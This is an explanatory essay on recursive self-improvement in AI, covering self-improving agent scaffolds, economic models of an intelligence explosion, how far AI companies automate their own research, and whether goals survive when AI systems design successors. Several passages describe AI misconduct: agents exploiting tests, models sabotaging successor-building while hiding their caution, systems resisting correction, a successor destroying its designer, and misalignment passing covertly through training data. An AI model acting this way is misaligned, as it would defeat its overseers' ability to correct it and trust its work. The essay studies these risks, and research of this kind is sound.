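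Researchers looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. But programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may reflect how people and machines normally edit, making large changes first and polishing later.

A better experiment would keep the model fixed and vary only the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose starting with an agent that has no tools, then letting it run tests, then letting it search code, and finally letting it write and keep its own tools. At each stage, the researchers would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. This would help separate scaffolds that let a model do something new from those that only let it succeed sooner. Nobody has reported running the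 experiment. The results from the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² don't settle which kind of scaffold they produced, because a scaffold that gets more out of a limited number of attempts would raise their scores even if it didn't let the model do anything new.

### Agents that choose training data

If agents could train models well, they could raise a limit set by the weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one part of that work, the choice of training data, in *PARETORSI-GYM*. They gave agents a small language model and asked them to improve it in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at once. The agents searched Hugging Face for datasets, chose examples and set a few details of the training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. After each of five rounds, the agents saw the model's test results, but the final scores came from tests they never saw.

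The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, raised the average score by 2.3 percentage points. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and a third system lost 0.3. These figures come from the round with the best visible scores, which was not necessarily the last. Scores improved most in medicine and programming, and usually fell in mathematics. The largest gain was in medicine, where one model went from 23.7 to 38.5 per cent. That model had often failed to end its answers with the letter of an option, so some of the gain came from learning the format rather than medicine.

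More rounds did not reliably produce better models. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the visible scores peaked before the last round, and later training often undid earlier gains. Agents added fewer new datasets as the rounds went on. Two runs by the same agent shared more datasets than two runs by different agents, and this overlap was no greater when both runs involved the same model. A good human engineer, by contrast, would presumably adapt the data to each model's weaknesses.

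The agents trained models with three to seven billion weights, but did not run on those models. Training a small model did not improve Opus 5, so the experiment is closer to improving a product than to self-improvement. It does test a skill that an agent would need to train itself or a successor, and the results suggest that agents have some of that skill but use it inconsistently.

### Which kinds researchers have demonstrated

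AlphaEvolve had already shown that agents can improve products, and they can also improve scaffolds. The evidence for scaffolds is fairly strong because it comes from several independent systems and includes gains on tasks not used in selection. In every case, though, people supplied the language model and designed the rules for accepting changes.

No agent in these experiments improved its own weights. Methods for this exist, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues mention one in which a model generates the edits that drive its own training. Zhang and colleagues say the Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the scripts that train its language model, but they left this for future work because training is expensive and complicated. No agent designed a new model to replace the one it ran on, either. Wang and colleagues' agents controlled little more than the data, and the models they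 trained were far too small to take over the agents' work.

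## Whether AI systems that build better AI systems would keep accelerating

If AI agents could design and train their own replacements, each generation might arrive sooner than the one before. That depends on how much each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Researchers have argued about this since 1965 but have only recently begun to measure it.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good made the original case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

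1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step is fairly secure. If the first such machine is better at design than the people who designed it, it could probably improve on their work. But the fourth step needs an assumption about the size of the gains. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine then builds a better machine, as Good expected, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

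In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something that intelligence can't replace. Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", has treated Good's argument as a question about returns on investment. A machine reinvests its intelligence in making more intelligence, and the result depends on how much it gains each time.

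Biological evolution has nothing like Good's third step. A cleverer fox may catch more voles and raise more cubs, but its cubs' mutations are no more likely to be useful. Evolution can change the mutation rate, and several of Lenski's twelve bacterial populations evolved much higher rates, but this did not make each mutation more likely to be useful. Humans come closest to an exception, because writing and science have made people better at inventing things. But those inventions improved tools, crops and dogs long before anybody could edit a gene.

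### A model of the feedback

Economists study this feedback with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given set of chips, and let R be the amount of research effort. With suitable units, software improves at the proportional rate

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

The number λ is the return to research effort, and it is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as fast. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of S slows further progress to 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, times its previous rate.

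With a fixed team of researchers, progress slows down. Evolution is similar, and the fitness gains of Lenski's bacteria also shrank over time.

The result can change if AI systems do the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes

S^(λ−β)

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Each time the software level doubles, the extra researchers multiply the speed of progress by 1.52 and the greater difficulty multiplies it by 0.71. Together they make progress 1.07 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long. If β is 0.75 instead, the difficulty multiplies the speed by 0.59, and the next doubling takes 1.11 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

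| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 34 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

When λ/β is above 1, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, about 15 years in this example. Nothing real can improve without limit, so the model must fail before then. For the first few years, an observer would see only a modest difference from a constant pace, at which ten doublings would take ten years.

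When λ/β is below 1, progress slows, but ten doublings still multiply the software level about a thousandfold. AI research by AI systems could therefore achieve a lot even without an explosion.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate λ/β from the history of human research. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just made up for the extra difficulty. The model then gives

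λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues, for example, assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore about 1, which is the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this kind of estimate across several studies. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson later made another estimate with Thomas Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Ege Erdil and colleagues used the history of chess programs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer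 vision.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

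Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. The data behind these estimates are also poor. For the estimates in the table, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field. This leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique that language model researchers took from computer vision. It also counts minor and important papers equally. For software progress, they had only an average growth rate, which they had to assume was constant.

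A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's work complained that half the inputs to one of its calculations were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The worry is reasonable for this whole group of estimates, because a small error in either growth rate can move the ratio across 1.

### Experiments need chips

The simple model includes only researchers, but AI research also requires chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and 90 per cent for experiments. Better software can multiply the number of AI researchers without providing enough chips to test all their ideas.

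Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing and one-third on people. If the two contribute to research in the same proportions, and the supply of chips is fixed, then doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. This cuts λ to a third of its value. With β at 0.5, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.2 makes each doubling take 1.23 times as long as the last, instead of 0.93 times. The same correction lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

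The calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well they can. In their basic model, researchers and chips replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips would not stop the acceleration. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, they hardly replace each other at all, so adding researchers without adding chips would achieve almost nothing extra. The available data on computing and wages are too limited to choose between the two models.

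Large experiments matter because some improvements work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. If that difference is inherent in the technology, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually run out of improvements they could use. But the difference may also exist because companies were buying more chips every year and so had good reason to look for methods that suited large models.

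More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This helps more with experiments of a fixed size than with experiments that have to grow along with the largest models.

The supply of chips isn't fixed, either. A company with a better model can earn more money and buy more chips to help make the next one. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback in a fuller version of their model and show that it could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. But the feedback depends on factories, power stations and building permits. They report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such an acceleration would therefore probably take years, whereas one that needed only software could be much faster.

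### More researchers or better ones

The simple model also treats a better AI researcher as equal to a larger number of ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly points out that if numbers could always replace ability, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models.

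Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much work they do per chip on those tasks. Research needs both to keep accelerating. With efficiency gains alone, it would wait for people to finish the tasks that only they can do, which is the limit in the partial speed-up formula. Capability gains alone would spread the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

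Tadepalli estimates the growth in capability using METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the lengths of METR's test tasks and calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people.

As with λ/β, the return on each kind of progress has to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. Tadepalli's main estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from scattered studies of past progress.

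The more useful result is that the growth rate of efficiency matters more than any other input. No draws in the fifth with the slowest growth produced an explosion, but 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest growth did. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies could presumably narrow the range with data they already have.

The 49 per cent figure is probably too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. The estimate for capability also relies on tasks that a computer can score. If AI systems improve more slowly at choosing research questions than at fixing bugs, each doubling of the time horizon will automate less than 60 per cent of the remaining work.

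### What AI companies measure

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its codebase in May 2026. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that the share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent in February 2025. The number of lines accepted per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

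These figures show that AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic, but they don't measure how much faster its research goes. Engineers may still decide what to build, check the results and reject poor versions. At Google, for example, AI systems write more than 75 per cent of production code, but only 11.9 per cent of proposed changes go through with little human interaction, according to *递归自我改进* (2026), by the Chinese news site Huxiu.

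Anthropic's second measure is closer to research. Its staff divided the company's model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI has automated it. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

The rise is very fast, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. As Tadepalli notes, it also published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how it rated any one task. Even if the tasks that Claude leads took no time, the other 74 per cent would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times. Claude presumably makes those tasks faster too, which would raise the limit.

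Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. This may be the most relevant of Anthropic's measures, because choosing experiments well matters more when chips are scarce.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

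OpenAI scores its models on an RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index, which includes tasks such as fixing research systems and running machine-learning experiments. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or the way it combines their scores. The scores therefore can't be read as percentages of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

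Each company thus uses its own measure, and none of these measures captures how much faster research goes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) complain that companies don't systematically report how much of their progress comes from AI-generated ideas. They also find no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

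### A test on unpublished research questions

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

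R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes the test, in which each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a virtual computer, web access, credits for graphics chips and $3,000 to spend on the language model. One paper received 2 points out of 6 and the other received 1, so the reviewers rejected both. They criticised the experimental design, conclusions the results did not support, and writing that made it hard to tell what the agent had found. A separate run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

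The agents did well at work that people could specify in advance. They read earlier papers, set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete manuscripts without help. They did badly at choosing which hypothesis deserved a week of computing and at abandoning failed ideas.

The agents' own reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. In ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent never accepted its own work, but it didn't correct the main problems either. When several automatic reviewing tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline.

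Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them harder to please, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the result helps explain how AI systems can write most of a company's code without taking over its research. In AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine, people supplied a score that the agents used to choose which changes to keep, whereas part of the work in open-ended research is deciding what would count as success.

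### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the feedback is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and follow one turn of the loop:

- Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
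- The better model makes research more productive.
- The extra research has to be enough to double the efficiency of algorithms again at least as quickly.

With the ratio of software growth to research growth at about 1, research output has to double for every 4.5 points, or grow by about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

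The best available figure is lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey reported in the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research output by about 48 per cent instead of the 100 per cent required.

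Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Engineering is also only one part of research. These are good reasons to think the feedback was not self-sustaining on average over the period.

However, the recent gain per point may be higher than the average. If AI gave no help during the first 8 points and the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has probably been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

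Evidence on the pace of progress is mixed. In the system card for Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace that was due to AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic's research that METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty".

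These two findings are closer than they look. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of a doubling. But outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

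Even a true doubling of speed would not show that the acceleration sustains itself. A company that gives every engineer a good coding assistant may work twice as fast from then on without speeding up again. The acceleration can continue only if each new model speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He interprets the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as showing no improvement. Those results count against a general acceleration in research ability, though the RSI Index rose over one recent generation of models. The two measures need not conflict, because models may improve quickly at experiments that a computer can score while making little progress on less clearly defined problems.

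Cunningham and colleagues think an uneven acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. AI systems might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy. The acceleration might also be brief. For instance, if the code that runs a model's calculations on a chip is 50 per cent efficient, its efficiency can at most double, however intelligent the AI system improving it is. Once the code reached that limit, AI researchers would have to find improvements elsewhere.

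Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed published experiments on self-improvement and found none that shows it reliably accelerating.

### Forecasts

Several people who run AI companies expect the feedback to become much stronger soon. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, which tentatively extrapolated that AI systems could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

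Later statements point the same way, though their source is a personal blog. The post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", and that chief executive Sundar Pichai expected AI to speed up Google's development further over the next year. According to the same post, OpenAI gave a new Astra model its "High" rating for self-improvement in November.

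Whether Amodei's statement is true depends on what he means by recursive self-improvement. If the term covers any AI system that helps make its successor, recursive self-improvement has started. Anthropic's own researchers have used a much narrower definition, in which a technology fully automates its own improvement, and no publicly known system does that.

Forecasters outside the companies have been more cautious about a large acceleration. In August 2025, METR surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It asked whether growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. They answered before Anthropic and OpenAI reported most of their recent gains, so they might give higher figures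 now.

Clark and the superforecasters were also predicting different things. An AI system could become able to build its successor without tripling the speed of progress, if it had to wait for the same experiments as human researchers. The extrapolation in the many-author paper is also about how long the projects are that AI systems can complete. It would support a forecast of explosive progress only with an assumption about how much research speeds up once those projects no longer need people.

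The people closest to the work have information that outsiders lack, including their companies' unpublished results. They also have commercial reasons to expect success, although Amodei's forecast comes in an essay that asks for slower development. Their forecasts deserve more weight on what AI systems will soon be able to do than on whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards, because continued acceleration depends on returns to research that nobody has yet measured well.

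## Whether an AI system can pass its goals to the successor it designs

If AI systems design their own successors, people will directly set the goals of only the first few. The behaviour of later systems will depend on whether each system passes its own goals to its successor. A goal here means an outcome that a system tends to bring about in many situations, whether or not it has any feelings about that outcome.

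Animals don't choose their offspring's drives. Hunger has lasted for hundreds of millions of years because animals born without it starve, a process biologists call purifying selection. An AI system designing its successor can deliberately copy a goal, check the copy and correct it, so goals might last better in AI lineages than drives do in animals. But if systems with altered goals do just as well as the others, purifying selection won't remove them, and preserving the original goal depends on the designer's checks.

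### Losing 1 per cent in each generation

Suppose each generation has a 0.99 probability of keeping some property, such as honesty towards its developers. The probability that it lasts n generations is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 for ten generations and 0.37 for a hundred. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a hundred generations, the chance of loss in each one would have to be about 1 in 950. A hundred generations would take just under four months at the rate at which AIDE² accepted rewrites, and about 14 years at OpenAI's average interval between main releases.

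This calculation makes three assumptions, each of which can be wrong: the risk is the same in every generation, losses are independent, and nothing restores a lost property.

The risk of losing a goal each time a system designs its successor could rise, because a more capable successor is harder to check. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and grows by a twentieth of its value each generation, the goal has a 51 per cent chance of surviving 30 generations, compared with 74 per cent at a constant risk. But a more capable designer may also be better at checking. If the risk shrinks by a twentieth of its value each generation instead, the goal has an 82 per cent chance of surviving forever. Goals could become more or less stable, depending on whether skill at checking grows faster than its difficulty.

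Losses in different lineages can share a cause. If a hundred lineages each have an independent 1% chance of losing a property in each generation, about 37 will still have it after a hundred generations. If they all inherit the same hidden weakness from one model, nearly all may keep the property or nearly all may lose it.

Restoring a lost property can greatly increase how often a lineage has it. In each generation, let a be the chance of losing the property and b the chance of regaining it once lost. In the long run, the lineage has the property in a fraction b/(a + b) of generations. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.1, that is about 91 per cent. But someone has to notice the loss and be able to reverse it. If a system that has lost the property resists correction, b may be close to zero.

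Goals can also shift gradually. A hundred small steps in random directions typically take a lineage about ten steps from where it began, while a hundred steps in the same direction take it the full hundred. Selection by a flawed proxy can push the steps in the same direction. A designer that compares each successor only with itself may approve every step, so it also needs to compare the successor with a much earlier ancestor. Not all drift is harmful. In AIDE², for example, exploitation of tests became less common although Srikanth and colleagues had not selected against it.

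### Löb's theorem and the cautious designer

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied an idealised designer that builds a successor only after proving that doing so will serve its goal. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls such systems tiling agents, because each one approves the construction of another very like itself, with similar goals, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

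An AI system, A, designs a successor, B, to pursue A's goal, G. Both reason in the same formal system, T, and take an action only if they can prove in T that it leads to G. B is meant to be smarter than A, so A can't predict everything B will do and check each action in advance. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) point out in *Vingean Reflection* that a system able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A therefore has to reason about B in general terms, a requirement they call the Vingean principle.

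A's general argument might run as follows:

1. B will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action leads to G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Everything B does will therefore lead to G.

A has to prove the second step within T, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this, even though A already acts on proofs in T. Löb's theorem says that whenever T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, T also proves φ. So if T could prove the second step for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1, and A could not rely on its proofs.

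The reasoning behind the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be the sentence "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. If T proves ψ, it can also prove that it has proved ψ, and the two results together give φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
2. We assumed that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining the two, T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ".
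3. That sentence is ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
4. T can therefore prove that it proves ψ, and by the second step it proves φ.

The argument works whether φ is true or false.

A can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if T can prove that system sound. That successor would in turn need its own successor to use an even weaker system. Each generation would therefore be able to prove less than the one before, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each generation to be more capable. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would also face this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, if it tried to justify a new proof searcher on the grounds that the searcher's proofs could be trusted in general.

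The obstacle doesn't show that B would abandon the goal. B may be completely reliable, but A can't establish this by the obvious argument.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they said these only partly solved the underlying puzzles. The mathematician Nik Weaver describes two of their constructions in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none reasons in a system weaker than a set minimum.

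Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to decide whether to trust a particular conclusion, which is an easier problem. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting part of its code off limits. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, suggested a similar compromise, with a top level that never changes and a powerful system beneath it. The Darwin Gödel Machine already works roughly like this, since its rule for choosing parents is fixed. The obstacle matters more when a system can replace the part that approves changes.

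Other proposals alter the logic or add an assumption. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and it offers two that don't. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) formalized the step from "provable" to "true" in HOL4, a program that checks proofs. Their work depends on a large-cardinal assumption, a strong axiom that certain very large infinite sets exist. The designer therefore still has to trust something it can't prove, but mathematicians know this assumption well.

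*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent A that acts on proofs in a formal system T must already believe that T is sound, even though T can't prove it. If A is allowed to hold this belief outside T, it can apply it to the proofs of its successor B as well as its own. People trust arithmetic in much the same way. But B will also act on a belief it holds outside T, and A's trust covers only what B proves within T, so the same problem may arise again for B's belief.

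No AI company approves its next model by formal proof, and Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real systems would rely entirely on proofs. They defend the proof-based approach as the best formal model available for reasoning about a smarter successor. The usual model of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected value, does not satisfy the Vingean principle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on assumed probabilities, such as how likely the agent's memory is to be correct.

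A designer could also approve its successor on statistical evidence. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that accepts each change to itself only if the evidence meets a standard set by a fixed error budget. Suppose we want at most a 5 per cent chance of ever accepting a harmful change. We could allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error in the first generation and halve the allowance in each generation after that. These chances never add up to more than 5 per cent, so the system has at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding harmful changes over any number of generations.

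The tests have to become stricter each time, which takes more and more trials, and a fault that never appears in a test can still get through. The system in the paper avoids some of the risk by leaving its base model unchanged and modifying only a small adapter and the code around the model. This also limits how much the system can change, because testing can only select among behaviours that the base model already produces.

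### Salib's argument against self-improvement

An AI system that can't be sure its successor will share its goals might decide not to build one. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People fear a smarter AI system because it might pursue other goals and they might be unable to stop it, and a smarter successor would threaten its designer in the same way. Salib uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, to mean that a system good at pursuing a goal will act as if it feared whatever threatens that goal.

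He imagines an AI system that makes paper clips and builds a more capable one to collect steel for it. The new system starts taking apart the hardware the first one runs on, and destroys the first system when it tries to intervene.

Copying the first system's goal may not solve the problem. If the goal counts only the paper clips that a system makes itself, the copy will count only its own, and it can make more by eliminating its designer. The designer could prevent this by making both systems work to increase a single score, stored in one place. Salib still expects alignment to be hard, even for a system that modifies its own code, because more capable systems can develop dangerous subgoals. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib adds that a system whose goals had changed would try to keep the new goals rather than change back.

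Whether an AI system refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor. If it recognises the danger before it can align a successor, it will wait. If it can improve itself before it recognises the danger, it may do so without knowing the risk. Salib considers the first order much more likely, because humans can already recognise the danger but still find alignment difficult. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems get to decide.

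Nothing like this has happened so far. Today's language models can explain Salib's argument, yet they write most of the code at the companies that build their successors. They may not yet be the kind of system he has in mind, but his argument might fail for several other reasons.

An AI system may not care what its successor does. If its goals are limited to a task, as Boudry expects of software, it loses nothing if its successor has different goals. It would have no reason to refuse to build a successor, but also no reason to improve itself in secret, which is the danger that Salib argues is less likely than feared.

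Developers may overrule a system that does care whether its successor shares its goals. A model that refuses to help build its successor is less useful to an AI company, which can retrain it or use another model. Directed selection would then remove the caution that Salib's argument relies on, or favour systems that hide their caution and sabotage the work.

A cautious system might also decide that building a successor is worth the risk. Suppose it can make 10 million paper clips on its own, while a successor would make 100 million if it shared the goal and none otherwise. Building the successor produces more paper clips on average if the chance that it shares the goal is above 10 per cent. If the system expects its developers to replace it next year anyway, it would make fewer paper clips on its own, so an even lower chance would be enough.

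Competition could push AI systems into building successors that none of them wants. Salib replies that AI systems may be able to cooperate more easily than humans, citing recent work in algorithmic game theory. One well-known result of this kind, published by Mihály Bárász and colleagues in 2014, concerns two programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem guarantees that both find the proof and cooperate, rather than wait for each other forever. Neural networks are much harder to read than such programs, and Salib calls them black boxes when he explains why alignment is difficult. AI systems that can't verify each other's intentions face much the same competitive pressure as rival companies.

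Finally, some improvements carry little risk to a system's goals. A system could run on more chips or speed up its existing calculations without building a different mind. It might become much more powerful this way before it had to face Salib's problem.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A designer may also pass on traits without intending to. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on them, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the training.

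More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. In one experiment, the researchers trained the teacher to write insecure code, and it became broadly misaligned. Its student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data.

The trait seems to pass because the teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher's trait comes from a small change to those weights, and training the student to imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, tends to change the student's weights in a similar way. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. When the teacher and student came from different base models, the student usually did not acquire the trait.

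A company that trains a new model on the output of an older, related model could pass on a bad trait even if every example looked harmless, which limits what a designer can achieve by inspecting training data. But the experiments covered only one step from teacher to student, and naming a favourite animal is far simpler than pursuing a goal. The results also suggest that a company could block most of this inheritance by using an unrelated model as the teacher.

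### Safety in programs that AI systems rewrite

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed a safety property over many generations. Language models repeatedly rewrote small programs, often to make them use fewer resources. The original program, called the founder, checked permission before every protected action. A rewrite might store the result and check again only when the user's access token changed. This version passed all the tests and used fewer resources.

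After four generations, the researchers changed the rules. One change, for example, let someone higher up withdraw permission without altering the token. The rewritten program then continued without permission, while the founder, which still checked every time, worked correctly.

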